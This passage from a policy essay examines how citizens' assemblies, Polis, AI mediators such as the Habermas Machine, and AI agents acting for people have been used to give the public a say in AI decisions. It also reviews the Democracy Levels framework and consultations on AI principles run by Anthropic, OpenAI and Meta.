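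The best-known success is a 2015 consultation about Uber by the Taiwanese forum vTaiwan. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) reports that close to 2,000 people took part and split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both sides agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance. The participants weren't a random sample, because the organisers had invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook. The forum didn't have a random sample when it took up AI regulation in December 2024 either. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) records 104 online voters, whom the Polis software divided into five groups, and 44 people who chose to attend a workshop. The groups averaged about 20 people, so a few votes could change which statement ranked first.

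A convener can instead invite a random sample to use Polis. Anthropic used Polis with a roughly representative sample of Americans when it asked them about its model's principles. Even then, participants get no briefing and don't have to consider anyone's reasons. Of the three methods, only the assembly normally produces a set of proposals in the participants' own words. A deliberative poll measures support for options that the organisers wrote, and Polis shows where agreement might lie. The assembly's report would be the easiest result to hold a company to if the company had promised in advance to obey it.

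### AI as a mediator

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and researchers have tried to use language models to avoid these problems. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that democratic legitimacy depends on reasoned discussion.

Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how much each member would endorse each draft. The system then picks a winner "by simulating an election", according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 essay by several of its developers. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

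The tests involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges rated them higher for clarity and fairness. Groups were less divided afterwards. Opinions also converged on some topics in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample. After the first round, the statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size. The versions revised after members' criticisms gave the minority more than its proportional weight, and people may disagree about whether this is a fault or a useful protection for the minority.

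Members exchange views only through the machine, and its designers decide what it should aim for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an objection by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus. A system that looks for statements everyone will accept may hide a disagreement that the people in charge need to hear about. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, similarly objects that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views, and adds that there is no established international standard for such AI tools. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

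### AI as a stand-in

A mediator still needs people to write, read and respond, and some researchers now want AI agents to do this on people's behalf. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) opened a public website, described in *HABERMOLT*, where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and joins debates while they are away. The agents propose and rank statements, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

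When the paper was written, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. Many of the opinions were very similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote by themselves had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for those written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the language model's own view. Users rarely intervened, and only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one.

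Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have run a larger test. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, recruited Americans to match the population on age, gender, race and politics, and kept 746 of them after an attention check. Each person helped to divide a budget between four AI safety priorities in three different ways, in random order:

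- in direct discussion, they argued their own case in a conversation with four AI agents playing invented people
- with a pluralistic agent, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued for them
- with a single AI, one model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

In head-to-head ratings, average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI, so the agent closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. It closed 68 per cent of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82 per cent on a measure of fairness. Participants changed their own budgets more after speaking for themselves, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 with an agent. Some of that change may be noise, because no control group answered twice without any discussion in between.

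None of the participants deliberated with other people, so they were guessing when the researchers asked how an agent would compare with a discussion among humans. Their opinions split evenly. The study shows that people prefer an agent that argues for them over a single AI that interviews them and then writes the budget alone, but not that an agent can replace a member of an assembly.

Experiments in which agents represented invented people gave more reason for caution. In 1,000 open-ended debates about policy, the agents agreed so readily that every debate ended at the first opportunity. To force some disagreement, the researchers ran 5,947 more debates, this time about budgets. An agent pulled the result closer to its persona's wishes if it was told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later. People who learned this could instruct their agents accordingly, and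 80 per cent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

### Can simulated participants consent?

To consent to something, a person has to know roughly what it is and be able to refuse. An invented persona can't do either. A company that tested its release policy on a million personas might usefully learn about likely objections, but no member of the public would have agreed to the policy. The votes that the Habermas Machine predicts aren't consent either, so group members need to see the winning statement and have a real chance to reject it.

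An agent that a real person has briefed is a harder case. People let lawyers negotiate for them and politicians vote for them without approving every word. A citizens' assembly doesn't have everyone's consent either, since most people are never invited. So the fact that an agent spoke on a person's behalf can't be a decisive objection.

Delegation is acceptable when people choose their representative, can find out what it did and can undo it in time. Habermolt nominally offers all three. The 83 users who never revised an opinion may have been content, or they may never have looked, and nothing on the site shows which. The site also fills in missing votes by placing each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. A user can therefore count towards the result on a statement that neither they nor their agent has read.

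Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could debate information that companies can't share with the public. This would ease the problem of secrecy, but users would be less able to check their agents' reasoning. For example, a user who hasn't seen a confidential safety test can't judge whether the agent drew the right conclusion from it.

Chwalisz and colleagues accept AI that translates or transcribes, but oppose agents that exchange arguments in people's place. They also argue that people learn to weigh evidence and live with disagreement by doing it. Losing that practice would matter even if every agent represented its user perfectly.

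AI might instead help people accept a decision that goes against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 181 participants a map of other people's predicted views, with recordings about the experiences behind those views. All participants then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the map trusted the process more and considered it more legitimate. This is a good result if the process is fair, but a company could use the same tool to make people feel better about a decision they had no power to change.

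In a decision about frontier AI, the developer under review might also own the model used to represent the public's views. Google DeepMind researchers worked on both the Habermas Machine and the pluralistic agents. In Anthis and colleagues' simulated debates, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the four other models. The choice of model can therefore shift the result, so an AI company with a stake in the decision shouldn't choose the model.

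## How much power can be handed over, and for which decisions?

A company that asks an assembly about a new model can treat the answer as a suggestion, an order or something in between. The Democracy Levels framework, by Ovadya and colleagues, is a scale for how much decision-making power a company or government has transferred to a democratic process. They modelled it partly on the scale for self-driving cars, on which control passes in steps from the driver to the machine.

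At level zero, a democratic process has no role in a decision, and each of the five levels above that adds one. In order, the process informs the decision, specifies it in enough detail to carry out, makes it binding, starts automatically, and controls its own rules.

### Releasing a model at each level

Suppose a company has finished a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The chief executive wants to sell it to everyone, but an assembly of 100 people chosen by lot might prefer to restrict it to organisations that defend networks, or to keep it private.

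- L0, unilateral. There is no democratic process. The chief executive can release the model to anyone at any time.
- L1, informing. The chief executive convenes an assembly, chooses its question and receives its recommendations. Even if 90 members want to restrict the model, the chief executive can sell it to everyone, or adopt only the recommendations that suit the company.
- L2, specifying. The assembly writes a decision that staff can carry out as it stands, such as a list of permitted customers and the tests the model must pass before anyone else can buy it. The decision takes effect by default. The chief executive can amend or veto it, but only by a procedure or on grounds fixed beforehand.
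- L3, binding. The chief executive can't amend or veto the decision. The exceptions are decisions outside the remit and those that an agreed procedure finds infeasible, for example because they would be illegal. But the chief executive still chooses whether to call an assembly, and can avoid a refusal by not asking.
- L4, automatic initiation. The company commits in advance to conditions that trigger a binding process, such as any model reaching a certain score on a hacking test. The chief executive can no longer skip the assembly, but can change the trigger for later models. If the commitment covers only release, the company can also use the model internally without asking.
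- L5, control over the rules. Democratic bodies that check one another decide when assemblies meet, how they work and what triggers them. The chief executive can't rewrite the procedure, but still controls everything outside its scope, which might include training, the budget and the safety tests that the assembly relies on.

The chief executive loses the power to overrule the assembly at L3, to bypass it at L4 and to abolish it at L5. L3 is weaker than it sounds because the company still chooses which decisions go to an assembly. Without breaking any promise, it could hold binding assemblies on ten harmless models and release the one dangerous model without an assembly.

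### Advisory and binding decisions

L1 is purely advisory, and decisions are binding from L3 upwards. L2 covers a wide range between them. If the chief executive can veto a decision for any reason by publishing a letter, the assembly is still only advisory, although its advice is awkward to refuse. If a veto requires an independent panel to agree that the decision would break the law, the process is almost at L3.

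A decision is binding when the company or government has given up the power to ignore or veto it. A public promise to comply isn't enough, because whoever made it can break it. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separate an authority's commitment to obey from its legal and technical ability to bind itself. To bind itself, a company might sign a contract that an outside body can enforce in court, or give a trustee one of two digital keys needed to release a model.

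In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore uses "binding" in a looser sense. She proposes that AI companies consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots, and that people then revise the results into a global constitution for AI through slower deliberation. The constitution would bind as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and companies that flouted it would damage their reputations and perhaps lose access to joint research or computer chips. She concedes that many signatories violate the Declaration daily. A company willing to accept these consequences could overrule the constitution, so by the stricter definition it would be advisory.

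*The urban right to AI* proposes an alternative four-tier scale, adapted from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation. It places user studies and advisory boards in a tier where authority remains private. In a higher tier, communities have formal authority, backed by powers such as enforceable audit rights.

Even a company at L5 can't protect an assembly's decision from the state. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that authority over AI belongs in public institutions and that even the most principled corporate document can't constrain state power. The American order against Fable overruled Anthropic, and it would have overruled an assembly just as easily.

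### Whether a process deserves the power

Moving up the levels is risky if the process is poor, since the company would then have to carry out a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues list 13 dimensions of quality in three groups:

- Process quality concerns the assembly itself. Its members should represent the population, have the information that matters and weigh it properly. Their decisions should be concrete enough to act on. The process should withstand manipulation and low turnout, and outsiders should be able to understand and verify it.
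- Delegation concerns whoever is giving up power. They need to build the process into their normal operations, commit to its results and be able to bind themselves to those results.
- Trust concerns everyone else. The public should know about the process, be willing to take part and accept it as legitimate, and watchdogs should be able to hold the company to its promises.

An assessor records these on a form called a Democratic System Card and then judges the highest level at which the process could be trusted. According to a sample card for the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, the machine doesn't inform its participants, and someone might gain extra influence by submitting an extreme opinion. These faults are serious in a process with binding power but matter less in one that only advises. Most of the card's questions begin "To what extent", and it has no pass mark, so a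 company and its critics could fill in the same card and reach different conclusions.

A second form, the Levels Decision Tool, uses questions to help an authority decide which level to aim for. Effects on outsiders, high uncertainty and a need for diverse perspectives favour a higher level, while emergencies, complex interdependencies and clear existing law favour a lower one. A lack of expert consensus can favour either, depending on the circumstances. Rapid change is a reason for caution, though a process that repeats or adapts can partly make up for it.

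The tool gives mixed results for the hacking model. Most of the model's victims would be people who had never bought it, and nobody knows how attackers would use it, so the public has a strong claim to a say. But the model's effects depend on complicated technical facts that could change within months. The tool does not weight or score these considerations, so it cannot settle the matter.

It also includes questions about the company's convenience, such as whether a legitimate process would reduce criticism. These questions may help persuade executives, but they could also lead a company to choose the lowest level that keeps its critics quiet.

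### Which decisions suit the public?

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision helps or harms outsiders, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify running the process. Releasing the hacking model meets all three conditions. Choosing a chatbot's default tone probably doesn't, because a user who dislikes it can change the settings or go elsewhere. Their own examples of suitable decisions include setting the safety thresholds that a highly capable model must meet before release. Like *The urban right to AI*, they would leave purely technical decisions to experts.

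Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August, develops this into a division of labour with four tasks:

- Setting values. An assembly decides what society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept in return. It can work slowly because there is no incident to deal with.
- Diagnosing incidents. Experts work out what went wrong, since the task is urgent and specialised and may involve sensitive information.
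- Responding to emergencies. Officials act, but within limits that an assembly helped to set in advance.
- Reviewing conduct. Afterwards, an assembly judges whether the institutions involved acted legitimately.

For the hacking model, an assembly might authorize officials in advance to suspend a model for 14 days, after which the suspension would lapse unless a court confirmed it. If somebody used the model to attack a hospital, experts could investigate and officials could act the same day, and an assembly would review their conduct some months later. This arrangement answers much of the objection that assemblies are too slow and can't keep secrets.

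But the review at the end is a weak check on decisions that nobody can reverse. If the company had let people download the model, an assembly could condemn the release but couldn't recall the copies. Secrecy is still a problem too, because the members can't judge whether officials acted reasonably without learning what those officials knew. And Xiyue doesn't specify what should happen to an institution that fails the review. Without a penalty, the assembly's verdict would be only advisory.

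### When values and technical risk can't be separated

An assembly seems ideally suited to deciding how much risk to accept, and some industries set numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and they don't specify how likely a harm may be.

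*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains how, once somebody has set a limit on risk, experts can estimate which capabilities would exceed it and which safeguards would keep the model below it. An assembly could set that limit.

AI companies may set their risk tolerance without consulting the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a zero for how it defined its risk tolerance, partly because there was no evidence that it had asked the public what risks were acceptable. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 51 and 78 per cent of surveyed experts agreed that third parties should set risk thresholds, but a third party could be a regulator instead of a citizens' assembly.

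A formula from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes it possible to test this division of labour. It gives the strength of evidence that a clean safety test must provide before a company releases a model:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

L is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. O is the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous. A clean test result has to multiply those odds by τ or less, so a smaller τ means more tests.

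The assembly sets L because it expresses a value, and the experts set O because it is an estimate. Suppose the assembly chooses 100 and the experts think danger and safety are equally likely, which makes O equal to 1 and τ equal to 0.01. The experts must also say how often a dangerous model would give a harmful answer in the test. The calculation counts a model as acceptable if it does so half as often. If the dangerous model's rate is one in 100, the company needs 915 tests with no harmful answers. If it is one in 10,000, the company needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions.

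The experts have far more influence than the assembly. The number of tests required rises only with the logarithm of L, so if the assembly cared 100 times as much about avoiding a dangerous release and raised L from 100 to 10,000, the number would only double, from 915 to about 1,830. Lowering the experts' harm rate by a factor of 100 would multiply the number of tests by about 100. And if the experts initially put the odds of danger at 1 to 100, with L still at 100, their optimism would exactly offset the assembly's caution: τ would equal 1, and the company could release the model without testing it at all.

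Nobody can measure those starting odds for a new kind of model, so they depend on the experts' judgement and, if the company employs the experts, perhaps on its interests. Someone must also decide how rare a failure has to be before it stops mattering, so the choice of harm rate isn't purely technical either. At a rate of one in 100,000, the company would need 921,028 clean tests, more than nine times the 100,000 that Kaur uses as a feasible maximum. Skilled testers who reliably expose dangerous models could provide the same evidence in far fewer attempts, but experts would have to estimate how reliable the testers were.

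So the division of labour fails if the assembly chooses a number and then has no further involvement. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in risk management generally, where an organisation can't easily fix its objectives at the start because they are so closely tied to what it finds later.

An assembly could also decide how to handle uncertainty. It might require the most pessimistic of three independent estimates, or bar the company's own staff from choosing the starting odds. It could also meet again once experts had worked out how much testing and how many months of delay its number implied. Kaur wants developers to publish the threshold with the values of L and O behind it, and a later review could check those values against events. These steps take longer and make members rely more on experts' explanations, but they prevent a technical assumption from undoing the public's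 decision unnoticed.

### Limits of the framework

A level measures how much power has moved, so how well the new decision-makers use it must be assessed separately. Ovadya and colleagues place the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, although Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. They also describe a hypothetical British assembly on AI persuasion, in which 100 people chosen by lot deliberate for 60 hours and the government must respond but doesn't have to comply. Judged by level alone, the unrepresentative board would rank well above the assembly.

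Levels also apply only within a given scope, and a narrow scope can make even L3 trivial. A company could hold a binding vote on whether to release its model in March or April and truthfully report that it had reached L3. That would rank above Anthropic's consultation on its model's principles, which reached only L1 but dealt with a much more important question. Ovadya and colleagues expect an authority to specify the scope, but their scale doesn't measure how much that scope matters.

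Some useful arrangements don't fit on the scale. For example, a law might require an assembly before every major release but let the company reject its advice. At L1, the company chooses whether to start a process. Processes start automatically only at L4, where their decisions are also binding. The law would fall between these two levels. It wouldn't stop a release, but the company would have to hear the public's objections first.

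Several of the framework's authors have a professional interest in deliberation. Six of the 14 listed an affiliation with the AI & Democracy Foundation, a non-profit whose team has designed or led more than 30 deliberative processes and supported pilots at several frontier AI companies. The foundation's *For AI companies* offers help with designing such processes and fitting them into a company's operations. Two other authors worked at Meta, which has run its own consultations. This experience probably helped them see practical obstacles, such as a company's inability to bind itself, but it also gives them a reason to favour a scale on which a company rises from the lowest level by holding a consultation it is free to ignore.

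## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

AI companies have consulted the public since 2022 through online votes, surveys, deliberative polls and interviews by a chatbot. All the exercises described below were advisory. Most were about how a chatbot or an AI agent should behave, and none were about whether a company should train or release a particular model. At least one led to changes in the principles behind a model on sale, and another led to changes in the wording of a company's rulebook. For most of the others, it is hard to identify any decision they changed.

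### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A model picks which of two answers to the same prompt better fits a principle, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. Whoever writes the list therefore has some influence over the model's behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, let members of the public supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened.

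A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants then used Polis, the software that sorts voters into opinion groups, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

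The researchers turned these votes into a trained model in five steps:

- Moderation. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
- Selection. They ranked the statements by Polis's measure of support across opinion groups and kept the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off came out at 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement needed about 85 per cent support in each, or everyone in one group and 72 per cent of the other.
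- Merging. They combined statements that made the same point, so that a popular idea wouldn't count several times.
- Rewording. They rewrote each statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
- Training. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic.

Huang and colleagues are open about how much judgement this took, and some of their choices matter more than they seem to. The selection rule favours principles that hardly anyone opposes, so a question that seriously divides Americans would probably drop out, and the developer would go on answering it alone. The moderators also rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent with email access can, so companies now have to decide whether it should.

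The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

The resulting models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 72.4 and 85.2 for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. On a test of social stereotyping, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. Anthropic's model scored slightly higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, although the paper labels this score inconsistently.

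On a test of political opinions, the public's model gave answers slightly less like Americans' own than the model with Anthropic's constitution did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model won't answer much like any of them. But on questions with a factual answer, the public's model was often more forthcoming. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

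The researchers trained one model of each kind and had no direct way to measure whether either followed its constitution. The public's principles may well have caused the drop in bias, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is often the hard part.

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of deliberation, objects that the participants knew too little about the task. It cites entries such as "AI should be more convenient" as evidence that nobody had explained what a language model can do or what the list was for. It also points out that a constitution affects only one part of training, so the public had no say in anything else about the model.

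Another criticism, from *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants favour would govern the model for everyone. Polis's scoring does little for minorities whose members are scattered across both opinion groups.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to avoid this problem in STELA (Bergman et al., 2024). They held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, rather than with a sample of the whole population. They showed participants the kinds of answers language models give, and worked out from the conversations which norms people wanted a model to follow. Discussion can bring out the reasons behind a preference, which a vote on Polis can't. But a few small groups can't represent a country, or even everyone who shares their background. STELA was a research method, and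 Google made no commitment to train its products on the results.

Anthropic used one idea out of 95 from its public consultation. When it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it disclosed that it had added a principle on disability rights from the project to Claude's constitution. The public's list included a principle favoring the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". This is the clearest case so far of a public consultation changing what a company trained into a commercial model.

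In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it after consulting the model and a few outside experts, and Claude's tens of millions of users had no part in it. She argues that the 2023 experiment had already shown that public input was workable, and that Anthropic lacked the will to seek it again. The company may have had other reasons for not doing so, since principles for a much more capable model are harder to write by vote. It was free to replace its constitution without consulting the public again.

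### OpenAI's grants and its rulebook

OpenAI began by paying other people to design the consultations. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that a committee of employees and outside experts chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries, and that the company gave each team $100,000. The teams built and tested tools, including video discussions, public audits of AI models and new voting methods.

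Many of the teams found that opinions about AI changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single consultation may go out of date quickly. Some also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which made them keener on whatever the model did. The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that opposing groups could both accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants, even those on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But a few people in each session thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering a question, and majority voting overruled them.

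In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into its models. Landemore, who advised the grant program, considers what followed tiny relative to the number of people OpenAI can reach. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August it published the results of a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

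OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

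The 80 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, which OpenAI calls underspecified. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. If so, the model may partly have been predicting what people like, and its judgments would have matched theirs even where the Spec gives no useful guidance.

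OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. A reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. Separately, a researcher read people's explanations and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed some things that the automated approach missed, such as that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say if it had misunderstood them. Staff reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

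OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, regardless of the topic or politician. The new rule is clearer but permits roughly the same content as the old one.

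OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political content for particular audiences, which OpenAI turned down because it could enable political targeting of individuals on a huge scale. Many also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with this in principle but postponed the change until the company had better safeguards.

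OpenAI's reasoning about political content is sensible. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt has no particular reason to think about a campaign that sends ten million tailored messages. But an assembly would have heard about that risk from a speaker and then voted. OpenAI chose a method that left the risk out, then cited that omission as a reason not to follow the result. It accepts that more consequential changes need more deliberation.

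Survey participants had also written and rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. One version of the dataset includes contradictory criteria. For a question about the economics of polygyny in Senegal, for example, some people wanted the model to leave religion out and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

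To test the criteria, the researchers used them to score new answers and asked 982 people to rank those answers. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. Outsiders can therefore use the dataset to check how far a model's behaviour departs from what these participants wanted. OpenAI is not obliged to act on any gap, and Hitzig and colleagues repeatedly state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not the company's.

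According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Nobody outside the company takes part in the approval. OpenAI does report that public feedback has led to many changes, through feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised consultations. This may be true, and a public rulebook certainly makes criticism easier.

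### Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums gave participants briefing material, experts to question and other people to argue with, all of which the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises lacked. Meta runs the forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using the deliberative polling method. Participants meet in small groups on Stanford's online platform, and each group drafts questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

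- In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in Meta's virtual-reality products, as Landemore recounts.
- In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed which principles should guide generative AI chatbots, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024).
- In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how AI agents should personalise what they do and how agents and users should interact. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* gives the two questions.
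- In 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI wearables, such as smart glasses. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results the following June.

In Meta's 2023 forum, most participants accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 per cent before the forum to 54.4 per cent afterwards, a net change of about 18 people. The shift shows why it matters who prepares the briefings, because a company that sells AI benefits when the public warms to it, but it is too small to be evidence that these briefings were biased.

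Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the 2023 forum as a complement to the advice Meta gets from experts, academics and others when it develops policies. That role doesn't oblige Meta to reply to the forum's advice, and without the kind of itemised response that DemocracyNext recommends, outsiders can't tell how far the forum influenced Meta's chatbots.

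In November 2025 several companies held a joint forum on AI agents. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as participants. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how people should use agents and where users find them most valuable. CIP also took part, and its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a related round of CIP's own international survey, about how much people are willing to trust agents.

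If the public wants agents to ask permission before they spend money, for example, a company that complies alone might lose customers to a rival whose agents are less annoying. A joint forum could in theory solve this problem if the companies all agreed beforehand to follow the result. But the forum asked for feedback, not for rules that would apply to everyone who took part. The companies named did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

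### Eighty thousand interviews

Anthropic has since consulted many more people. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. The interviewer asked each person a fixed set of questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and followed up on their answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories, and Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

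The largest group, 19 per cent, wanted AI to take over routine work so they could concentrate on more meaningful tasks. When the interviewer asked about the reasons for such wishes, many people said they wanted more time with their families. The most common worry was unreliability (27 per cent), followed by jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and the loss of human autonomy (22 per cent). About 15 per cent worried about gaps in AI governance.

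These people had all chosen to use Claude and to talk about it, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public at large thinks. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that asking about hopes before fears may have made the answers more positive. Anthropic also controlled every stage of the study. It says its researchers define a study's questions and goals before Claude drafts the interview guide.

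Anthropic says on its research page that it turns such findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. In its report on the interviews, it says more vaguely that they inform how it builds Claude, confirmed the importance of existing work and led to another study, on users' wellbeing. The interviews, the largest of these consultations, have therefore had a less visible effect on Claude than the votes of 1,002 Americans did.

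A separate survey reached people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Twenty per cent trusted the federal government to do so, and 43 per cent trusted independent experts. Asked for their top three ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent of respondents picked legal liability for companies that cause harm, 44 per cent picked putting safety before growth, and 29 per cent picked independent watchdogs with real power.

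Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result this unflattering to AI companies. The survey's respondents mostly distrust companies as decision-makers. Alongside the result, Anthropic cited its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing and government authority to block or recall dangerous models. Those proposals would limit Anthropic's power if a legislature adopted them, but the company can still decide for itself how to respond to the survey.

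### Why companies keep the final say

The best-known study of this question is *Going Public* (2023), for which Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked in the AI industry or studied participation. Most thought public participation was good, but it was expensive, and the few people inside a company who worked on it were often scattered across teams. These employees worried about exploiting participants, and their companies had no incentive to be open about what they did. It was also hard to consult people about general-purpose models, which are not built for a particular use. As a result, participation was piecemeal and gave the public no power to make decisions.

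Anthropic used an AI interviewer to speak to 80,508 people in a week, which no team of human interviewers could have managed in 2023. Consultation has become much cheaper, but participants have gained no more power over decisions. This suggests that cost kept consultations small but was never the main reason they were advisory.

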